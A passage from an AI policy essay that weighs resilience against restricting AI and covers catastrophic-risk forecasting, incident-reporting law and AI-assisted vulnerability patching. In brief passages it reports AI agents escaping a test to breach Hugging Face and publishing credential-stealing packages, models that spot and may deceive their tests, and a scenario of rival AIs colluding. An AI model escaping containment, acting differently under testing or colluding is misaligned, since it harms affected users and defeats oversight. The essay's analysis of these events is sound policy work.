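- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts people because of harm that someone expects, before anyone has demonstrated it.
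- It limits the freedom of people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

An intervention doesn't need all three features to count as restrictive, but Narayanan and Kapoor want a stronger justification the more of them it has, and a stronger one still if a less restrictive alternative exists. They consider voluntary testing of models before release not very restrictive, and think it could give defenders time to prepare if governments do it well. They even allow that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

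Narayanan and Kapoor fear that restrictions on AI would keep expanding. To keep a capability scarce, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and eventually customers' access to closed ones. It might then want to approve each release, or control where researchers can travel. Unlike nuclear weapons, AI is one of a series of digital technologies with both good and bad uses, so a government may keep the powers it acquires for AI and apply them to the next technology.

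Their main precedent is encryption. The American government once feared that encryption software would let criminals communicate in secret. It imposed export controls, proposed that the software include a back door for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein proposed a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to post any bomb-making instructions online. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

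The encryption case shows that a government can badly overestimate the danger of a new technology, but not that governments always do. Encryption mainly protects its users, so its spread was good for security. It's much less clear that the spread of a model that can help design a virus would be. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention dynamite, which terrorists used widely after its invention, leading Americans to accept more surveillance.

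A test came within weeks, when the American government ordered Anthropic on June 12, 2026, to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* describes this as the first known time the United States has used export controls in this way. According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks, such as finding software flaws.

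The order had all three marks. It was precautionary, because the concern was what someone might do with the method. It fell on people who had done nothing wrong, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, and in effect on every customer, because Anthropic cut them all off to be sure of complying, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains. It came in a letter that cited national security authorities but, according to a company statement quoted by Willison (2026), gave no specific details of the concern. The Commerce Department ended the order on June 30, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*.

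The restriction gives both sides some evidence. It was about as blunt as Narayanan and Kapoor had warned, and any defenders who relied on the two models lost access along with everyone else. But it also showed how easily a government can restrict a closed frontier model. One letter was enough, though it would have had no such effect on a model that people had already downloaded.

### Many defenses instead of one

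Narayanan and Kapoor argue that resilience works wherever the danger comes from. A mail filter can block a malicious message whether a closed model, an open model or a person wrote it. When worms began to spread across the internet and cause billions of dollars in damage, companies improved their browsers and operating systems, distributed fixes faster, and paid people to report flaws. Governments didn't restrict access to computers. The transition was rough, and for a while 15-year-olds could take down some of the world's biggest websites.

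But spreading protection can mean either putting several defenses in an attacker's path or letting many organizations defend themselves separately. In the first case, if an attack has to get through three independent defenses and each stops 90% of attacks, only one attack in 1,000 succeeds. In the second, if 1,000 hospitals each have an independent 99% chance of holding out, the probability that all of them do is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000, so at least one will almost certainly be breached.

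That may be tolerable if the damage stays in one hospital, and Narayanan and Kapoor favor decentralization largely because it limits the damage from any one failure. But it isn't tolerable if a single failure is enough to cause widespread harm, as it could be with a contagious pathogen. Defenses are also rarely independent in practice, because hospitals often buy the same software. So resilience has single points of failure too, and somebody has to look for them. It also requires far more organizations to do their part than nonproliferation does, as Narayanan and Kapoor concede.

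### Four ways to govern a new technology

Narayanan and Kapoor take their idea of resilience from Marchant and Stevens, two legal scholars at Arizona State University whose *Resilience* (2017) compares four approaches to technologies with risks that are hard to foresee.

Regulators who use risk analysis estimate a danger from scientific data and then reduce it to an acceptable level. This lets them compare risks, but they have to fill any gaps in the data with assumptions. For two families of toxic chemicals, furans and dioxins, estimates based on the same experiments can differ 1,600-fold depending on the assumptions. Precaution means delaying or restricting a technology until someone has shown that it is safe. Its supporters have mostly declined to say how much uncertainty should trigger it or how much evidence should end it, and it usually doesn't account for the harm of going without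 the technology.

Liability makes whoever caused a harm pay for it afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor think it suits AI better than risk analysis or precaution, but they worry that causes will be hard to prove and that the threat of lawsuits will discourage useful development. Under resilience, society tries the technology knowing that some things will go wrong, watches for harm and prepares in advance to limit it. For Marchant and Stevens, resilience includes procedures such as periodic reviews, monitoring after a product goes on sale, and laws that expire unless legislators renew them, as well as practical resources such as stockpiles, backup systems, product recalls and kill switches.

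Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work to support relying on resilience, but Marchant and Stevens recommend a mix of all four approaches that depends on the context and the stakes. They write that "less precaution may be needed" where there is a good system of resilience, but that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. According to a summary by the ASU College of Law, resilience "cannot and should not replace" risk analysis and precaution entirely.

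Some of the tools that Marchant and Stevens recommend also conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's agenda. Recalls and kill switches don't work on open-weight models, whose release Narayanan and Kapoor count as promoting resilience. Marchant and Stevens list emergency authority as a form of resilience, while Narayanan and Kapoor treat its use as a warning sign, though Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably be less troubled by an emergency power that a legislature had defined in advance.

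### Which measures are really no-regret

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay of 2025 sorts resilience measures into four categories:

- **Broad societal resilience** protects the foundations of democracy.
- **Prerequisites for defense and policymaking** include research on AI risks, transparency rules and international cooperation.
- **Measures that help whatever AI becomes** include early warning systems, defenses against known risks, incentives for defenders to adopt AI, incident reporting, and legal protection for researchers and whistleblowers.
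- **Measures that help if AI is normal** include more competition, open model releases, wide availability of AI for defense, and polycentric governance, in which several regulators share oversight.

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that only the first three categories are no-regret. They acknowledge that measures in the last category might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They still recommend these measures for now, but cautiously, and they want governments to be readier to change course if AI develops differently than they expect.

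The table below applies the arguments of both camps to a few measures.

| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor's position | If AI stays normal | If AI becomes superintelligent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | No-regret | Shows which harms are occurring and where to defend | May give early signs of lost control, but helps only if people have time to act |
| Defender access to AI | Incentives to adopt it are no-regret; wide availability calls for caution | Helps defenders find weaknesses first | Strengthens systems at first, but fails if the defenders' own AI is misaligned |
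| Licensing | Reject it as nonproliferation | Reduces competition, and criminals ignore it | Leaves governments fewer developers to watch, but fails if an unlicensed one catches up |
| Open-weight release | Pursue with caution | Supports competition, research and defense, but also reaches attackers | May put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control |

Defender access appears in two of the essay's categories, and the difference between them matters because a government can pay a power company to test its network with AI without making the same model available to everyone. This provides much of the benefit of general access while avoiding most of the risk.

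"No-regret" is also a slightly generous label, since money spent on one measure can't be spent on another. But the first three categories seem to have support from both camps. The AI Futures Project, which calls Narayanan and Kapoor "maybe 75% allies", agrees with many of the specific proposals, including transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, incident reporting and international cooperation.

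### Dangers that nobody predicted

Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praises the 2025 essay as one of the best things he has seen on AI, but asks what happens if it's wrong. He grants that technologies normally go through a period of chaos before regulators impose order, as happened in American meatpacking and coal mining, and that attackers and defenders normally compete until they reach a new balance. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, he thinks AI breaks this pattern because its models develop abilities that even their developers didn't foresee. He concludes that governments may have to stop companies from selling some products because they are too dangerous.

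Narayanan and Kapoor reply mostly by asking how far he would go, for example whether he would ban open-weight models or require approval for every release. They argue that if supporters of extraordinary intervention can't specify the limits, the demands will keep growing as AI improves. This is a fair challenge, but it addresses the drawbacks of restriction rather than the claim that dangers may appear without warning.

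That claim is a problem for downstream defense. Schools can train their staff to recognize phishing because it is a known threat, but nobody can prepare a specific defense against an ability that nobody has thought of. General measures such as backups and emergency plans would still help, as would testing models before release. Surprise is also a problem for restriction, since a government that doesn't know which ability to look for may license a dangerous model and restrict a harmless one. Thompson's argument best supports a delay between when a developer discovers a new ability and when everyone can use it.

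Others say the evidence already exists. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that his company at first supported only transparency laws, so that governments could learn about the risks before deciding what else to do. He now thinks "the risks are clearly here" and wants more serious and binding regulation. If he's right, such rules would no longer be purely precautionary, and one of Narayanan and Kapoor's objections would not apply. His support is more striking because Anthropic would have to obey the rules, though a leading company may find them easier to comply with than its smaller rivals do.

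### Harm that nobody can undo

Trial and error is little help against irreversible harm, and the AI Futures Project wants to be ready for a world in which people get "exactly one chance" to handle the biggest risk. Marchant and Stevens's remark about irreversible harm supports the same concern.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that resilience, as they define it, includes action before any harm occurs, so that a shock such as the theft of a model's weights is less likely to hurt anyone. For example, a DNA supplier can prevent an epidemic by refusing a dangerous order. For misalignment, they rely on organizations extending trust gradually, so a robot that stole paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job. They also suspect that nonproliferation could make a catastrophe more likely by leaving everyone dependent on a few systems.

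The first answer is good where the attacker has to get past physical obstacles. The argument about gradual trust is weaker. The AI Futures Project points to Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, which called itself "MechaHitler" after an update in 2025. Its owners took it down briefly, and millions of people went on asking it for facts after it returned. The project also cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without their hospitals having formally adopted it. Neither case was a catastrophe, but both suggest that the most careful institutions don't determine how quickly people come to rely on AI.

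Better defensive AI might not help either. Narayanan and Kapoor want to judge AI by whether it favors attackers or defenders. The AI Futures Project replies that this makes no sense if both sides' systems are misaligned. In one branch of its scenario, the United States and China each rely on AI for protection from the other, and the two systems make a deal with each other.

Governments could easily keep the promise to change course if the evidence changes when the measure is a research grant, and fairly easily when it is a competition rule, but they couldn't keep it once an open-weight model had been released. Of the measures that Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to pursue cautiously, open-weight release is the hardest to reverse, so it is where being wrong about AI's future would do the most harm.

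The AI Futures Project expects AI to transform the world within about ten years, but it also argues that even people who expect this to take 50 or 100 years should prepare now. People today wish that earlier generations had done more about climate change and been more careful with antibiotics. This argument doesn't show which preparations are worthwhile, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor could also use it to support resilience.

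### Why not do both?

Restriction and resilience could complement each other. The delay from a restriction gives hospitals and software companies time to fix their systems, and good defenses reduce the damage if the restriction fails. Bernardi and colleagues take this view, and Marchant and Stevens in effect do too.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that nonproliferation draws attention away from stronger defenses. Politicians find it tempting because it puts the burden on AI companies and because the executive branch can act alone, whereas resilience requires legislation, money and cooperation between agencies. If society relies on nonproliferation and a technical advance makes models much cheaper to train, it suddenly loses its main protection.

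This is a plausible account of how politicians behave, but Narayanan and Kapoor don't offer much evidence that restrictions on AI have reduced spending on defenses. A restriction could also increase that spending if it convinced people that the danger was real. They warn against making nonproliferation the main defense, especially without also investing in resilience, and somebody who wants both can agree with that.

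Resilience and restriction sometimes conflict. A ban on open-weight models would take them away from defenders and independent researchers as well as criminals. A rule that makes models refuse all questions about software flaws would hinder the people who fix them. But testing a model before its release, or giving it to selected defenders first, restricts access temporarily to build resilience. Narayanan and Kapoor accept some measures of this kind, so the disagreement in practice is about how long a restriction may last, whom it covers and who decides.

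### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025, members of both camps met at a workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, to look for strong disagreements about the near future. They were surprised to find so few. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then drafted a joint statement, and Narayanan, Kapoor and three *AI 2027* authors revised it until they could all sign it. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

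They agree that AI will be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can do, just as well but faster and cheaper. They also agree that things would not be normal at all if someone built and deployed such a system within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful, but they don't expect this to happen.

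The policies they agree on go further than one might expect:

- Governments should require frontier developers to disclose their safety measures, and independent auditors should evaluate models during training and at the end of it.
- Whistleblowers and independent safety researchers should have stronger legal protection.
- Governments should build up the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing.
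- AI should spread through the economy, partly so that defenders learn to use it.
- Nobody should give current AI systems autonomous control of critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centers or government decisions.
- Governments should watch for any company whose AI is improving rapidly in secret.

Both camps also accept that nobody has solved alignment, and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. This is a concession from Narayanan and Kapoor, or at least a change of emphasis, since they have described misalignment as the most speculative catastrophic risk.

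The statement doesn't mention licensing, export controls or open-weight models, so it leaves the argument about nonproliferation unresolved. The signatories also still disagree about whether people could control an AI more capable than themselves without first solving alignment. Because the right policy depends heavily on which future is coming, both groups have begun working together on measurements that could help identify it in advance.

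## Reducing uncertainty: research, monitoring and incident reporting

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make better evidence a policy goal in its own right. They don't want governments to leave the work to experts, because measurements that might show which future to expect cost money, and many need data that only AI companies hold. Compromise can also work in research. A government can fund two studies that start from opposite assumptions, even though it can't both ban open-weight models and leave them alone.

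Some lawmakers have a similar aim. *California SB 53* (2025), a law on frontier models, refers to building a "robust and transparent evidence environment".

### What research can settle

The 2% estimate that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth reflected only what astronomers didn't yet know, because the asteroid's path was already set. Narayanan and Kapoor call this epistemic uncertainty, and more observations removed it. If an analyst puts the risk of nuclear war in the next decade at 10%, much of the uncertainty comes from events that haven't happened yet, such as a border crisis, and nobody can observe those in advance. This is stochastic uncertainty, and they doubt that further observation would reduce it much.

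"AI as Normal Technology" groups catastrophic misalignment with a possible asteroid impact because further observation or research could reduce the uncertainty about either. The fear of misalignment rests on assumptions about how AI systems behave and how organizations deploy them, which research could test.

The comparison with YR4 is inexact. Everyone agreed on what would settle the question about YR4, but a model that behaves well in a test may be safe or may be deceiving its testers, and the two camps will interpret the result differently. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves think evidence is unlikely to resolve the camps' differences, which is in tension with the claim that it could resolve uncertainty about the risk. Misalignment also involves some stochastic uncertainty. Even if researchers proved that a certain kind of system seeks power, the chance of a catastrophe would still depend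 on what companies and governments did next.

### Putting a number on catastrophe

Narayanan and Kapoor made their full case against risk estimates in July 2024, in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept that we can credibly estimate the probability of some catastrophes, such as asteroid impacts. Scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and know how impact frequency varies with asteroid size, so they can extrapolate to impacts that nobody has seen. For AI, people have proposed comparisons with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, adds that extrapolating from the deaths AI has caused so far would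 probably give a very low risk of extinction. But that estimate would describe today's technology, which isn't what people are worried about.

That leaves personal judgment. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament lasting several months, in which participants estimated various risks and tried to persuade each other, but few changed their minds. The median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median was 0.38% for "superforecasters", who have training in forecasting and usually do better than subject experts at predicting events such as elections and wars.

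Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't use track records to decide which forecaster to trust about rare events, as we normally could. In their thought experiment, two forecasters know the true probability of every event, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always reports the true probability, while the other never goes below 1%, so she overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. To be 95% sure that the first would outscore her, we would need about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and a trillion under another. Rounding up a rare event's probability barely hurts her score, but rounding down is dangerous because, under the first rule, a forecaster who says 0% can never recover her score if the event happens.

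Those figures are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck has a large effect on the comparison. If they answered the same questions, the hundred million forecasts would fall to about a hundred thousand, by a rough calculation. That is still far more forecasts about catastrophes than anyone will make and check.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who worry about AI are more likely to join the communities that produce such estimates. They don't examine biases that might make the estimates too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict freedom. But that principle is about legitimate government and doesn't affect how large the risk is.

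*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply by a product manager at Metaculus, points out that everyone makes claims about the future and that people understand phrases like "very unlikely" in very different ways. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is also a forecast, though not a numerical one.

The reply uses an example to show how numbers help. One person puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. An AI-enabled cyberattack then cuts off America's electricity for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises her estimate to one in a thousand, while the second expected the attack and barely changes their estimate. The first person's numbers are inconsistent. If she gave the attack a 1% chance and thought it would make the risk one in a thousand, her original estimate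 should have been at least one in 100,000, ten times her stated figure. But this error supports the forecasters, because nobody would have noticed it if she had said "very unlikely" both times.

Forecasts can also give useful warnings. Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and at 70% on February 11, 2022, while some newspapers and magazines were still saying it wouldn't. Russia invaded on February 24. But forecasters had many past wars to draw on, and the question was settled within months.

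Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome more forecasts of this kind about AI's economic effects, provided that the questions measure something meaningful. Metaculus users gave "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040 a 96% chance, but the question defined parity by performance on exams. The dispute is mostly about whether a number that nobody can check should justify restricting people. Narayanan and Kapoor say it should not, and they have the stronger argument. But governments still have to consider the size of the risk, since a decision to do nothing also assumes something about it.

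### What governments could try to find out

The 2025 essay announces five approaches to reducing uncertainty but sets out only four under headings.

**Research on risks.** Most safety research tests what models can do, and Narayanan and Kapoor find a "striking dearth of knowledge" about how attackers use them. The phishing experiment by Heiding and colleagues, for example, couldn't show how many criminals use AI or how much they earn. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to fund reviews of existing evidence and joint projects by researchers who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried such a project after its tournament and traced much of the disagreement to differences in worldview that went beyond AI. That finding is useful, but it doesn't suggest that more such projects would produce a consensus.

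**Monitoring.** Testing a model before its release isn't enough, because people can make it more capable afterward without retraining it. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to do this: giving the model more computing time for each problem, building it into a larger system with tools, and combining it with data that the developer never had. A new method of the first kind let Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A developer can't test every combination, so someone has to monitor how people use the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, models also distinguish tests from real use more often than they used to, so a test can miss a dangerous ability the model already has.

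Researchers are more likely to produce useful evidence if officials tell them what evidence they need. The essay's example is marginal risk, which several governments and advisory bodies have said would help them compare open-weight and closed models. Suppose 100 people could carry out a certain attack with search engines and existing models, and a new model would raise this to 105. The marginal risk comes from the extra five. A study that shows only that the new model can help with the attack doesn't measure marginal risk, because it doesn't compare people who have the model with people who don't. Researchers in biology have made this comparison in a randomized trial.

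Assessments of marginal risk can miss a cumulative increase because the baseline moves with each release. If 100 people could carry out the attack and ten releases in a row each raise that number by 5%, the total reaches 163. A government that compares each model only with the previous one could approve all ten because no single increase looks alarming.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to consider how much they would learn from any AI policy, alongside its benefits and risks. This criterion doesn't always favor the policies Narayanan and Kapoor prefer. Open-weight models make it easier for outsiders to study how a model works, but closed models may make it easier to find out what fraudsters do with them.

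### Who is counting

The AI Incident Database collects cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. Its cases come from news reports, so it records what journalists heard about and chose to cover. It is likely to miss losses that companies don't disclose and harm to people who never learn that AI was involved. A rise in the number of entries may reflect more harm or more press coverage of AI.

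AI companies also publish reports on misuse of their own models. Bengio and colleagues cite these reports as evidence that criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks. Goemans and colleagues mention a case Anthropic disclosed, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex attack system around Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, in the fall of 2025. Such reports can describe an attack from the inside, which journalists rarely can. But each company sees only the use of its own service, not what people do with downloaded models, and it decides what to publish. The public likewise learned of several break-ins by AI agents only because the developers disclosed them.

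The UK AI Security Institute's grants for protecting societal systems fund research rather than an ongoing count of harm. The institute also provides the secretariat for the *International AI Safety Report*, but that report summarizes what others have published, so it can't fill the gaps in their data. The 2026 edition calls AI-assisted scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, yet finds little systematic data on how common or severe they are.

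Laws could produce a fuller record, because a company has to report even when it would prefer not to. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains how much depends on that phrase. Lawmakers wrote the definition for AI products with a specific purpose and didn't adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers:

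- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

"Property" here seems to mean physical objects. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Since they did no physical damage, the incident may not count. Under the Commission's guidelines, serious cybersecurity breaches do count, but the guidelines don't bind companies or courts. It's also unclear whether the reporting duty covers models that companies use only internally. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. It didn't report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' login details.

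California's SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Members of the public can also report incidents, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, had a 72-hour reporting deadline in its 2025 draft, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

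LawAI thinks California's threshold for reporting incidents is too high. Three of the four categories apply only after someone has suffered physical harm, so a developer might not have to report that a foreign government had stolen a frontier model's weights. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which is hard for a developer to judge. The report can be a short description. The state may share it with certain officials but not with other developers that have the same weakness. The reports are also exempt from the state's public records law (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), so the public gets only an annual summary.

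LawAI would make companies report events that anyone can recognize, such as a theft of weights or an autonomous cyberattack by a model, whether or not they cause harm. It would also make them report near misses and give the state power to investigate. It wants companies to maintain reasonable ways of detecting incidents, so that they can't avoid reporting by not looking for them. For the EU, it suggests protecting companies from penalties when they report incidents, as aviation does.

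California may move in this direction. On November 18, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). These are still proposals. The state's new laws on who may audit AI systems don't require any developer to have an audit, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Narayanan and Kapoor said in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the federal government had taken no concrete action on transparency, auditing or legal protection for safety research, even though both camps wanted it.

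### Acting before the evidence is in

This evidence takes time to collect, which creates what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *Radical Optionality* likewise argues that delay is tempting when experts disagree but carries risks.

An example with invented numbers shows when waiting is better than acting now. A measure costs 10 and would avert a loss of 100. The chance of that loss is equally likely to be 2% or 30%, and a study could find out which. The average risk is 16%, so acting now yields an expected gain of 16 − 10 = 6. If the government waits for the study, it can skip the measure when the risk is 2%, and act when the risk is 30%, for a gain of 30 − 10 = 20. The average gain is then 10, so waiting is better by 4, provided that nothing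 goes wrong in the meantime.

But suppose some of the harm happens during the delay, so only a share *s* of the protection remains. Waiting is then worth ½ × (30*s* − 10), which exceeds 6 only if *s* is more than 22/30, or about 73%.

| | If the risk is 2% | If the risk is 30% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | −8 | 20 | 6 |
| Study first, all protection survives | 0 | 20 | 10 |
| Study first, 73% survives | 0 | 12 | 6 |

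A two-year study of a capability that will be in open-weight models within six months may well not be worth doing, even if the study is excellent.

The government could also start the measure and the study together. If it can put off half the cost until the results arrive, and cancel if the risk turns out to be 2%, it loses 5 in that case and still gains 20 in the other. The average gain is 7.5, more than it would get by committing to the whole measure at once. LawAI makes a related case that governments should build "optionality", the ability to respond to many possible futures. LawAI assumes a real possibility that AI will transform the world within ten years. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the timing, but they also want governments to be ready to change course.

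They would distrust almost every number in the example. The 2%, the 30% and the even odds between them would all be guesses. If the chance of the higher figure were 25% instead of 50%, acting now would lose 1. Bates, in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, also warns that "means are misleading" when estimates differ by orders of magnitude, and here the 16% average matches neither of the two possible figures. The size of the loss depends on people's values, since counting every future life that extinction would prevent can make it large enough to justify almost anything. The example also assumes that the measure works, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt in the case of nonproliferation.

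Using real forecasts doesn't help much, because the government would have to decide which forecasters to believe. If the loss were 1,000 and the measure still cost 10, acting would bring an expected gain of 20 under the AI experts' median of 3%, but an expected loss of about 6 under the superforecasters' 0.38%.

Researchers have a better chance of estimating how much protection would remain after a delay. That depends partly on how soon open-weight models match a new capability and how long hospitals take to install a software patch, both of which are measurable.

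## Cybersecurity: finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers use them

Narayanan and Kapoor draw heavily on cybersecurity to argue for resilience, because defenders in that field have decades of practice at finding and repairing flaws. AI speeds up some of this work for both attackers and defenders, but the rest still depends on people who already had full workloads.

### From a flaw to a repair

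A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use, for example to read private files or take over a machine. Somebody has to find it and report it to the software's maintainers, who write and test a repair, called a patch. Everyone who runs the software then has to install the patch. If an attacker gets in first, the victim has to notice and recover.

Two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, show how AI changes the early steps. Zvi's *The Hackening* collects accounts from people involved. Researchers found the flaws in October 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Dan Lorenc, who later helped test the repairs, knew only that something was coming in PHP when his team went looking. They found the same problem that night by giving a frontier model a very basic prompt to look for serious vulnerabilities. Attackers may have been quicker, since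 Amazon reported that someone was exploiting the problem by October 17, four days before the maintainers planned to publish the patch.

The whole industry is finding more flaws. Microsoft's November 2026 security release addressed 1,235 vulnerabilities, compared with 63 a year earlier, according to Observer's *Why Major Technology Systems Keep Experiencing Outages, and What Leaders Should Do* (2026). The security research firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 published vulnerabilities in 2026, over twice the 2025 total, and the firm's Josh Bressers attributes most of the increase to AI. These counts don't show how dangerous the flaws were or how many organizations have installed the patches.

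Reporting flaws is slower because somebody has to check whether each one is real. *When AI leaves the lab* describes a British government trial in which AI agents produced possible findings far faster than people could validate them. The best results came when teams gave the models narrow tasks within a structured process and kept a human expert involved in anything important. Volunteers who maintain free software may have no such process. Jaya Baloo, an executive at the security vendor Aisle, says in Help Net Security's *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?* (2026) that vulnerability reports are overwhelming these volunteers.

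AI can also help write patches, and Microsoft's figures suggest that a rich supplier can now produce far more of them than before. Other suppliers will have to choose which versions of their products to patch. In POWER magazine's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover*, Leo Simonovich, a Siemens Energy executive, expects many to maintain the current versions and abandon older ones that customers still use.

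Attackers can also find a flaw by studying what its patch changed. The PHP maintainers therefore planned to release the patch before describing the flaws, but it came out more than six hours early. Lorenc apologized for the stress he had caused by shipping repaired versions early.

A poorly tested patch can break a system, but careful testing leaves the system exposed for longer. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase, among others. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, blamed a software patch for the failure of a classified network at the National Security Agency. Other outages had more ordinary causes, such as a newly installed router that flooded the air traffic control network. The libertarian Cato Institute's *Why We Shouldn't Rush to Blame AI for All Those Recent Outages* describes the disruption as growing pains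 and argues that things could have been worse if AI hadn't found the flaws. That is plausible, but nobody can measure how many attacks this prevented.

A working patch may still not get installed. In 2017, according to SC Media's *Closing the 'risk window'*, a government warning about a critical flaw went to an out-of-date list of recipients at the credit bureau Equifax. It never reached the people who had to install the patch, so writing the patch faster would have made no difference. The breach that followed exposed data on 147 million Americans and cost the company a $700 million settlement.

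AI can help detect attacks by sorting through more activity logs than people have time to read, but somebody still has to decide whether to cut off a system that patients or customers are using. Recovery may be the slowest step. Simonovich says AI can find and exploit a weakness within 15 minutes, while companies that run critical infrastructure take months to discover an incident and recover from it. Backups help with recovery only if the attacker hasn't reached them.

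### Why defenders might come out ahead

Narayanan and Kapoor think defenders have an advantage because of their deeper access to their own systems. A software company can read its own source code and run as many tests as it wants before releasing a product, while an attacker usually has to work from outside and avoid notice. If the company finds and fixes a flaw before release, attackers never get the chance to use it.

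"AI as Normal Technology" draws on three precedents, including the software industry's recovery from computer worms and the bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders to report flaws privately. Bounties give people who find flaws a legal way to profit from them, but they work only if the company has the money to pay for reports and the staff to fix the flaws.

The third precedent, automated testing, is the closest to AI. A fuzzer feeds a program enormous numbers of strange inputs until something breaks. A symbolic execution engine works out mathematically which inputs would send a program down each of its possible paths. For years, both have found flaws on a scale that no person could match, and anyone could download them. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that both nevertheless became core defensive tools, largely because defenders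 had them too, along with better access and most of the funding. They question why language models should call for extraordinary intervention when society has already absorbed that change. In the 2025 essay, they add that Google has built language models into its own fuzzing tools, which it uses on open-source software.

Some newer evidence supports "AI as Normal Technology" on this point. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used several frontier models to search a copy of its own systems for weaknesses, and reports that every model found some worth patching. The British government trial also found that many models at or near the frontier scanned code about equally well when people set them up properly. So defenders can start now with whatever recent model they can get, though attackers can use these models too.

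But fuzzing is only a partial precedent for what AI can now do. When a fuzzer makes a program crash, a person usually still has to work out whether the crash can be exploited, build the attack and carry it out. AI agents can do much more of this work themselves.

The advantage of access also belongs mainly to the company that wrote the software. A hospital that buys a records system typically can't read its source code and has to wait for the supplier's patch. It can still examine its own passwords, settings and accounts, where many intrusions begin.

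Narayanan and Kapoor have become more worried about cybersecurity, though they never claimed that defenders would win automatically. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they write that AI agents may plausibly upset the balance between offense and defense. They aren't certain, but they think the evidence already justifies urgent action.

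### Finding flaws faster than fixing them

A patch protects only the people who have installed it. The main counterargument to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI speeds up the search for flaws much more than it speeds up installation, so defenders may end up with many known weaknesses they haven't fixed.

Suppose a hospital's technicians can test and install 100 patches a month (the numbers are invented). If 60 arrive each month, they keep up. If AI raises this to 600 a month, the backlog reaches 3,000 after six months, and doubling the technicians' capacity would still leave 2,400.

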